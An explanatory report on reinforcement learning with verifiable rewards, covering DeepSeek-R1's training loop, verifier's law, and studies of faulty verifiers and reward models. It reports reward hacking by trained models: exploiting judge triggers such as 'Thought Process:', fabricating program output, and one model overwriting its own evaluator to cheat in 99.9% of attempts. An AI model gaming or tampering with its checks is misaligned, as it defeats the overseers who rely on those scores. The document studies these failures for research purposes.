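# Why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not extend to open-ended work

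## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works, and why it is said to stop at checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at a task, using an automatic check of correctness to score each one. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It acquires most of what it knows in pre-training, by learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its developers then shape its behaviour in a second phase, post-training, which includes RLVR. The name dates from November 2024, when *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for post-training, introduced it for its final stage. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out a long working before it answers), with a detailed account of its training. In October 2026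 Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, described RLVR as the dominant recipe for training models that carry out long tasks with software tools.

RLVR suits mathematics and programming because a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. But much of the work people want from a language model is open-ended, such as writing a short story, planning research or giving advice. An open-ended task has many acceptable outputs, and no procedure settles which of them are good. A common argument is that RLVR cannot extend to such tasks. The strength of this argument depends on details of the training loop.

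### The training loop

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pre-trained model called DeepSeek-V3-Base, while DeepSeek-R1 went through several further stages. R1-Zero is the cleaner example. One step of its training ran like this:

1. The training program draws 32 questions. Each comes with something to check against, either a reference answer (a known good answer) or a set of tests.
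2. The model under training, known as the policy, writes 16 complete attempts at each question. One such attempt is a rollout. The policy picks its words with some randomness, so the 16 rollouts differ.
3. A verifier, in this case an ordinary program, scores each rollout: 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong.
4. For each question, the program works out how far each rollout's reward lies above or below the average for its group of 16. This is the group-relative advantage.
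5. An update adjusts the policy's weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

Training then moves to the next 32 questions. R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, which makes about 5.3 million scored attempts, and no person graded any of them. Running code against tests takes time, so DeepSeek's engineers ran the checks while the model was writing new rollouts to avoid holding up the training.

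The algorithm in steps 4 and 5 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward a half-written text will eventually earn. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group as its yardstick. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

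$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where *r̄* is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. The update multiplies each advantage by the ratio between the rollout's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and pushes the average of these products up. Two brakes keep the policy from lurching. A clipping rule caps the credit that an update can earn by changing the probability of any one rollout, and a small penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained drift within each stretch of training much more than over the whole run.

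Each rollout gets a single reward, though it may run to tens of thousands of tokens. If a rollout reaches the right answer through a mistaken step, the update reinforces that step along with the rest. The method relies on many rollouts to correct this, since mistaken steps should appear more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones.

### One group, worked through

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. A correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54. DeepSeek's formula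 does not specify which it means, and nothing here hangs on the choice.)

Other results for a group of eight follow in the same way:

| Correct attempts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
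| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

A lone success among failures gets a strong push, and so does a lone failure among successes. In the first and last rows, the eight attempts are all wrong or all correct, so every reward equals the mean, and the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. To avoid dividing by zero, implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *AgentMath* (2025) does. Every advantage is then exactly zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update except the drift penalty. The policy therefore learns only from problems that it solves sometimes but not always.

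Such groups are common when problems are very easy or very hard. Liu and colleagues note that if the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* independent attempts comes out all right or all wrong with probability *p*^G + (1 − *p*)^G. For groups of eight, that is about 10% of groups at a success rate of one in four, and 92% at one in a hundred. Doubling the group size to 16 only lowers the 92% to 85%. To keep the share of wasted groups steady as a problem gets harder, the group has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/*p*. Some later recipes discard these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it has at least one right and one wrong attempt.

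Even with a perfect verifier, reinforcement learning needs a starting model good enough to succeed occasionally, because it works by making those successes more frequent. DeepSeek first tried it on smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on its main mathematics test. As their answers grew longer, these models began repeating themselves. Gains came once the team moved to models of 32 billion parameters and more.

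### What DeepSeek used as a check

R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward scored the answer, and the format reward scored whether the model had put its working between designated tags. Rollouts in a group of wrong answers could therefore still earn different rewards if only some got the format right. The table above covers only the accuracy reward. Both rewards came from fixed rules. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer. For programming, a compiler ran the submission against test cases. Science questions were multiple choice.

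DeepSeek shaped the training questions for its R1 models to fit the check. The roughly 26,000 mathematics questions each have a number, an expression or an equation as the answer. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. The 22,000 questions in physics, chemistry and biology are all multiple choice, with four to eight options each.

DeepSeek sometimes had to build the check itself. It used a set of more than 7,000 competition programming problems to prepare example solutions, but the official test cases were not public. It had one of its earlier models write programs that generated candidate tests. It discarded the tests that known correct submissions failed, then selected from the rest those that known wrong submissions failed. Reliable checks in these fields are partly engineered, and they can contain errors.

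Training with these rewards raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition whose answers are all numbers, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Later models have long since surpassed these scores, but the results persuaded many researchers that a simple loop with a dependable check could produce long, self-correcting chains of reasoning without human examples of such reasoning.

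### Why the reasoning rewards contained no learned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method than RLVR, can score open-ended text. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model, a network that turns an answer into a score, to predict those choices, and then train the policy to raise that score. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 is the usual example. RLHF and RLVR can use the same policy update, but their scores come from different sources. A reward model can score any answer, including a poem, but the score is an estimate learned from a limited set of comparisons, and training the policy to raise it may produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. A verifier's scores are usually correct, but it works on far fewer tasks.

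For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek decided against using reward models to score either final answers or individual steps. It said that learned reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, meaning that the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of doing the task better. Retraining the reward model to fix those errors would also take more computing power and complicate the whole process. The wording in the first version of the paper was more tentative: a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" (quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). For step-by-step scoring, the team also found it hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step is correct.

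DeepSeek's evidence for reward hacking comes from a different part of the project. R1-Zero reasoned well but was poor at conversation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares a system's answers to everyday requests with those of a baseline, it won 24.7% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, won 70.0%. To produce R1, the team therefore added fine-tuning on example answers, a round of reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, more fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and a second round of reinforcement learning. Only that second round used learned rewards, one for helpfulness and one for safety, to score general requests, while rules still scored mathematics and code.

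DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because the team had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* illustrates the problem with a training curve in which the helpfulness reward rises while the model's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, get worse. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. One curve from one reward model cannot show how general the problem is. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, gives a further reason for the order of the stages, saying that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier rounds had made the model's reasoning solid.

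R1's scores at each stage offer evidence for both sides of the later dispute. The round of rule-based training raised accuracy on the mathematics examination from 59.0% to 74.0%. The same round raised the AlpacaEval score from 50.1% to 55.8% but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder requests, from 77.0% to 73.2%. Practice on checkable problems thus did little for answers that a reader has to judge. The final round, which briefly used a learned reward, raised AlpacaEval from 62.1% to 87.6% and Arena-Hard from 75.6% to 92.3% without lowering the scores in mathematics and programming. The learned reward evidently taught the model something within 400 steps.

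Part of the gain on Arena-Hard may come from the similarity between the training signal and the test. DeepSeek had trained the helpfulness reward on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3, not people, had compared, using a prompt that followed Arena-Hard's format. Both tests also used a language model as the judge, and a language model's preference is an imperfect measure of the quality of the work.

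DeepSeek counted rule-based rewards as robust, along with a language model that compares an answer with a reference answer, so long as the answer is short and well defined, such as a phrase or a single sentence. It found that this comparison carried over poorly to long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in the Nature version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that for tasks without a reliable signal they relied on human annotation to create examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They write that scaling it up on such tasks "remains an open challenge".

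### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) states the same idea more generally in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about as much work to check as to do. Others are harder to check than to do. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

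Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
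- Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Each of these properties has a counterpart in DeepSeek's training loop. With 5.3 million attempts to score, a check that took a person ten minutes would have required nearly 900,000 hours of work. Noise matters because the sign of the advantage determines which outputs the policy becomes more likely to produce. A continuous reward helps when every attempt in a group fails, since it can still separate a near miss from a much worse attempt. R1-Zero mostly did without a continuous reward, which is consistent with Wei's account. He notes that most benchmarks have a strictly right or wrong result, and that averaging over many examples yields a continuous score anyway.

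Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the record of benchmarks includes few tests of hard-to-verify tasks. Wei himself remarks that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Nobody has measured verifiability across tasks either, so "proportional" can't be taken literally.

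The conclusion people draw from the law about open-ended work also doesn't follow. Under the law's bolder half, easy checking is sufficient for success on a solvable task, but the argument about open-ended work requires easy checking to be necessary. Only the looser half covers tasks that are hard to check, and it implies that training on them gets harder, not that it stops.

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. With an answer key, a competition problem can be checked at a glance, and a good set of tests makes code similarly quick to check. For other tasks, preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will settle many answers, but an obscure name still has to be looked up.

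### The argument and its premises

Put together, the case against extending RLVR to open-ended work runs as follows.

1. RLVR improves a policy only by making the attempts that the check scores higher more probable than the attempts that it scores lower.
2. The policy therefore learns whatever the check rewards, including the check's mistakes. Over millions of attempts this yields real skill only if the check is cheap, exact and hard to game.
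3. Open-ended tasks have no such check. Every available substitute is dearer, less exact or easier to game.
4. So RLVR will not do for open-ended work what it did for mathematics and code.

The first premise describes the algorithm. The first sentence of the second premise has strong support, but its second sentence is a matter of degree, because nobody has shown in general how exact a reward must be. R1's final 400 steps suggest that an inexact reward can be useful for a while. The third premise covers open-ended tasks as a whole, though many contain parts that a program could check, such as whether a research plan stays within its budget or whether a summary gets the dates right. The conclusion follows only if skill has to come from training on the task itself. If what a model learns from mathematics carried over to writing, a check for writing would hardly matter. R1's intermediate scores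 are evidence against such easy transfer, but they come from one model and from tests of conversation, which is quite different from demanding professional work.

People who make the argument point to four things that break when the verifier goes.

Rewards become noisy. In the group of eight above, one false pass would give a wrong attempt the same positive advantage as the two right ones. Graded scores add another problem. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, it can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in advantage. If half the attempts at a story score 0.70 and the other half 0.71, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed and half had passed. When the 0.01 gap is just scoring noise, the update still favors the attempts that happened to score higher.

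A judge, whether a reward model or a general language model prompted to grade answers, responds to features that usually accompany quality, so the policy can learn to exploit it by producing those features in poor answers. Random grading errors tend to cancel over many rollouts, but a consistent error rewards the same trick every time the policy tries it.

Feedback becomes sparse or late, because every attempt in a group may get the same failing score on a hard task, and some outcomes arrive only after hours or months of work. Checkable tasks can have this problem too. DeepSeek made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, where tests exist, because running the evaluations took too long.

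The mathematics check compares an answer with a known result, but a request for an essay has no such reference answer. A single example essay would be a poor substitute, because a good essay may share almost nothing with it.

### Contingent and fundamental obstacles

Each of these four obstacles could be contingent or fundamental. A contingent obstacle is one that more money, data, better models or better methods could remove, while a fundamental one would remain however good the models and methods became. Slow software tests are clearly contingent, and DeepSeek has already proposed running the evaluations alongside the training instead of waiting for them. The exclusion of proofs also looks contingent, because a program can check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language, even though an ordinary written proof is hard to grade automatically. Wei's first property is more likely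 to be fundamental. If competent readers still disagree about which of two stories is better when they have all the facts, faster hardware and larger reward models will not find a correct verdict. Some authors go further and offer proofs that no proxy for quality can withstand unlimited optimisation.

Whether an obstacle is contingent or fundamental doesn't determine how severe it is. A contingent obstacle may last for decades if removing it is expensive enough, and a fundamental one may have so little practical effect that nobody notices it. For instance, even if there is a limit in principle on how well a judge can grade essays, models might still be able to write far better essays than they do today.

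DeepSeek's statement is ambiguous about whether the obstacle is permanent. Guo and colleagues describe tasks for which a reliable reward model is "inherently difficult" to construct, which sounds like a claim about the tasks themselves. But in the same passage they hope that a robust reward model will one day resolve the issue, which would make the obstacle temporary.

Successful experiments are more informative than failed ones about whether an obstacle is fundamental. If a team successfully trains a model with a worse check, or with none, the obstacle it faced can be overcome, at least for that task and at that scale. A failure shows much less, because a better method may still succeed. Showing that an obstacle is fundamental requires an argument about what any check could do, and that argument is only as sound as its assumptions about the policy, the judge and the task.

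## Mathematics and code with faulty checkers

The argument against extending RLVR assumes that the check must be exact and hard to game. Mathematics and code are good places to test this assumption because a researcher can deliberately corrupt a reliable verifier, train a policy on the corrupted verdicts and still measure how many answers are correct. A late-2026 review, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), covers 58 studies of verifier errors, 46 of which trained a policy.

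### How exact the working checks are

A verifier can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Programs that compare an answer with a reference make errors that are mostly false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the reference answer was 448/15625 and the model answered 0.028672. An exact-match rule marked the answer wrong, although the two numbers are equal.

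According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but on average they recognise only 86% to 93% of right ones. On general science questions they recognise only 35% to 58%, so a rule built for one kind of short answer can miss half the right answers of another kind. One audit tested four configurations of widely used checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of reference answers, and they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the configuration.

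Tests for code tend to err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs, because they try only some inputs. Another audit in the review sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and for 28.5% of them found a wrong patch that would pass the tests. Having a language model write better tests did not reliably fix this, since 61.9% of the new tests wrongly rejected the reference patch. In formal mathematics, the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement may not express the intended problem.

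RLVR made its gains with faulty checkers, so it can't require strictly exact ones. How much error it can tolerate depends heavily on whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Why random errors only weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*, and nothing else about the answer affects these chances. A right answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The gap between them is

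$$(1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. If the two error rates add up to 100%, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward, so the reward carries no information about which are right. If they add up to more than 100%, wrong answers receive more on average and training favours them.

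GRPO's normalisation changes the size of this effect but not its direction. In a large group with a quarter of the attempts right, the error rates above give a mean reward of 0.275 and a standard deviation of 0.447. Compared with a perfect verifier, the average advantage shrinks from +1.73 to +1.18 for right attempts and from −0.58 to −0.39 for wrong ones. About 27% of the passes go to wrong answers, but to different ones each time, so training does not consistently reinforce any particular mistake.

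Verifier errors do more harm on hard problems. If only one attempt in a hundred is right, more than nine in ten of the attempts that the same verifier passes are wrong. Right attempts still earn a higher reward on average than wrong ones, but it takes many more rollouts for the difference to show.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) used an idealised model of GRPO to work out how the gap affects a whole training run. In this model, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if the gap is positive, stays the same if it is zero and grows towards one if it is negative. As long as the gap stays positive, noise would therefore slow learning without changing the final result. With a gap of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

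They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba's open Qwen family, with about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the unit tests' pass/fail results, at a different rate in each condition, and trained the model five times per condition, for 1,410 steps each time. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt.

| False positives | False negatives | Gap | Solved after training |
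|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of the gap predicted the direction of change in every condition. The policy improved even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs. The two conditions with a gap of 0.3 had different results, possibly because the verifiers differed in how often the programs they passed were correct. At the starting success rate, all the programs passed by the verifier with only false negatives were correct, compared with about one in six for the verifier with only false positives.

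These runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training. The prediction that it does also assumes no penalty for drifting from a reference model. With such a penalty, the same theory predicts that the policy settles at a level that depends on the gap, so noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing training.

The gap also does not capture everything about the policy. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, collapsed when 30% were flipped, though the gap was still 0.4.

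### Correcting for noise

If the checker's error rates are known, their average effect can be undone. Cai and colleagues injected 10% false positives and 20% false negatives into the rewards for mathematics problems and tried two corrections. The first subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by one minus the sum of the two error rates. A pass then counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14, which restores the average reward to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The second reweights the update directly and needs only the false-negative rate. Both must be applied after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the corrected runs scored close to runs trained with clean rewards.

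Uncorrected noise also did damage outside mathematics. Training on noisy rewards cut the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%, while training on clean rewards left it at 73.9%. Random error can therefore do more than slow learning, at least for a small model.

Cai and colleagues also trained four models with real verifiers. For each model, rewards from a language-model judge worked less well on average than rewards from a rule. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with the rule but only to 29.6% with the judge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 12.6% to 15.9% with the rule and fell to 8.7% with the judge.

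An audit of 500 answers in the same paper suggests a reason. The rule made 52 false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model judge made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. Dividing the judge's counts by 500 understates its error rates, because false negatives occur only among right answers and false positives only among wrong ones. The sum of the two rates, *a* + *b*, is at least 0.96 however the 500 answers divide into right and wrong, so the judge was hardly more informative on them than a coin flip.

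### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The formula for the gap assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Suppose instead that a verifier passes any answer containing a certain phrase, and that 2% of attempts contain it. Before training, the measured false-positive rate is about 2%, so the verifier looks nearly perfect. But attempts with the phrase always pass, so they have a positive advantage in any group where other attempts fail, and each update makes the phrase more common. Once every attempt contains it, every attempt passes, so the false-positive rate is 100% and the gap is zero. Random errors don't behave this way, because the policy can't cause them.

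In Cai and colleagues' analysis, when a checker's errors depend on some feature of the text, the expected update gains a covariance term that measures how much the verdict varies with that feature among equally correct answers. In one of their tests, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with false positives at 20% throughout. The checker still accepted correct answers at least 35 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, so the formula for random errors predicts clear improvement. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. (Gupta and Joshi give 20.4% for the noisy run, which would mean almost no change.) With the false-negative correction, the model reached 31.9%.

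Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted patterned errors in the verifier one at a time. They trained two small models for up to 500 steps to add and subtract long decimals, a task that a program can check perfectly. Moderate random noise delayed learning but barely changed the final score. False positives tied to a keyword were far more harmful. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with a sound verifier, 64.3% when any answer containing "Certainly" passed, and 0.6% when the keyword was "python".

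When the keyword was "Certainly", the model began its answer with the word and then did the arithmetic more or less correctly. Soon almost every attempt passed, so the rewards within each group were equal and learning stalled. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote something resembling a program and made up its output, so the update reinforced doing this instead of the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, their term for the average advantage that a sound verifier would give to the attempts containing the trigger. A common trigger tends to cause collapse if its conditional advantage is negative and causes a plateau if it is positive. A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to die out before it does any harm.

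A low error rate at the start is therefore poor protection. In another of their tests, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true one, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with an error-free verifier. They then narrowed the accepted range to the half on one side of the true answer. This verifier made fewer errors, but training with it went worse, probably because it taught the model to overshoot or undershoot.

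Patterned false negatives are much less dangerous than false positives, which reward wrong answers. A verifier that rejected every answer written in English rejected almost everything at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. The other model, OLMo3-7B, learned to fool the language detector with repeated words, and it improved too. A policy that gets around a false negative still has to answer correctly to earn a reward.

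The same thing happens with errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that rewarded stock openings so readily that 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Checkers that are ordinary programs also have loopholes. In one logic task, models were supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only their predicted labels, and trained models began listing labels instead. In a coding set-up where the policy could overwrite its own evaluator, one small model cheated in 99.9% of attempts and legitimately solved 1.2% of the problems.

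A flaw does this kind of damage only if the policy can find it and exploit it repeatedly. One researcher trained a model on Python exercises whose tests were known to pass some wrong programs. These false passes inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but they did not increase over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems barely changed.

### Random rewards that seemed to teach

A further result from 2025 appeared to show that the verifier might matter very little. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a gap of zero, so none of the 21.4-point gain could have come from information about which answers were right.

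Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Shao and colleagues attributed the Qwen model's gains to GRPO's clipping rule. They thought the rule amplified reasoning in the style of computer code, which the model already did often and well.

Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this suspicion with the hypothesis that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

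*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. It reports that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and that models outside the Qwen family improved. It argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its choices, and that whether this helps depends on how strong the model already is.

In October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* took the experiment further by replacing the questions with random tokens, and again assigned rewards by coin toss. An intermediate version of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but the results were very different with the random tokens alone. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Memorised test answers may still play a part, but the gains can't have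 come from the training questions or the rewards. The researchers' explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to strengthen it.

So a model that improves under a faulty verifier has not necessarily learned anything from it. For example, some of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's small gain with the judge in Cai and colleagues' experiments may not have come from the judge's rewards. A control run with coin-toss rewards can test for this. Two studies pass that test, so their models did learn from the noisy rewards. Rad and colleagues' policy gained only 0.6 points when the gap was zero, and in the study that flipped rewards by question, learning stopped when 50% were flipped.

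### What degree and kind of error RLVR tolerates

RLVR can often work with a verifier that gets 30% or 40% of its verdicts wrong at random, though the policy may need more rollouts and may finish at a lower level. False negatives are usually less harmful than false positives at the same gap. But no error rate is safe if the policy can produce the errors at will, and the rate measured before training is a poor predictor of this problem. Gupta and Joshi report that, among judges that compare an answer with a reference, those with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than before training, while those at 92% or more improved it. These figures are a rough guide at best, because a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't cover the answers that the policy will learn to write.

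This changes the second premise of the argument. The check can be inexact, but it must be hard to game, at least for the policy being trained and for as long as training lasts. The evidence covers a narrow range of cases because 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model, few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Occasional access to a sound verifier helps. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, the runs that had levelled off recovered most of their lost accuracy. Runs heading for collapse needed it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger, but it learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Open-ended work has no sound verifier to switch to. It also relies more on language-model judges, which typically err by accepting work they should reject.

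## Learned reward models that rank well and teach badly

When no program can check a task, developers usually use a reward model, the learned scorer at the centre of RLHF. They tend to choose one by its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs it puts in the right order. But in experiments, the reward model with the highest ranking accuracy often doesn't train the best policy, which suggests that exactness isn't the main thing a check needs.

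### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model learns from pairs of responses which one people, or another model standing in for them, preferred. It estimates the chance of each preference with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses, and *r* is the reward model's score. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response, a gap of 1 means 73% for the higher one, and a gap of 3 means 95%. For each pair, training reduces the loss

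$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})}\right)$$

which is 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 and 3.05 when it trails by 3. This pushes the scores apart on the pairs in the training data. It does not guarantee a useful gap between two responses that some policy will write later.

Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two responses' scores, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 3. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used benchmark with 1,865 prompts in six domains, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the good one highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow,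 and its score also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

### Perfect order, slow learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied a second property, reward variance. This is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, taken over the responses that the policy is likely to write. They proved that the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

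$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

however accurate the reward model is. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. The bound applies both to the proxy reward, which training optimises, and to the gold reward, a more trusted score that stands in for true quality.

The proof starts from an earlier result that the update shrinks with the variance. Learning could still be fast if these small updates grew quickly, so Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives of the training objective shrink too, which keeps the updates small for a long time.

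A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. One orders every pair correctly but gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, so learning can take arbitrarily long. The other gets nearly every pair wrong but scores one good response far above the rest, and the policy soon learns to produce that response, provided it already does so occasionally. This theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible response. Both theorems assume exact updates rather than updates estimated from a few rollouts.

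To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and rated responses. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five other reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from Pythia. For a sixth, they multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which shrinks the gaps between responses' scores but keeps their order. They then put all the reward models on the same overall scale.

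| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the pairs from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, unaltered | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For roughly the first full pass through the prompts, even training on the gold reward itself, the unaltered ArmoRM, raised the gold reward more slowly than training on a learned imitation of it. With longer training on an imitation, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

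The shrunken model is an artificial case, because it amounts to switching off half the prompts. The early lag of the unaltered ArmoRM is better evidence that variance matters in practice. Halfway through that first pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. But these figures cover only six reward models, including the one designed to fail. In a repeat with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance was 0.41.

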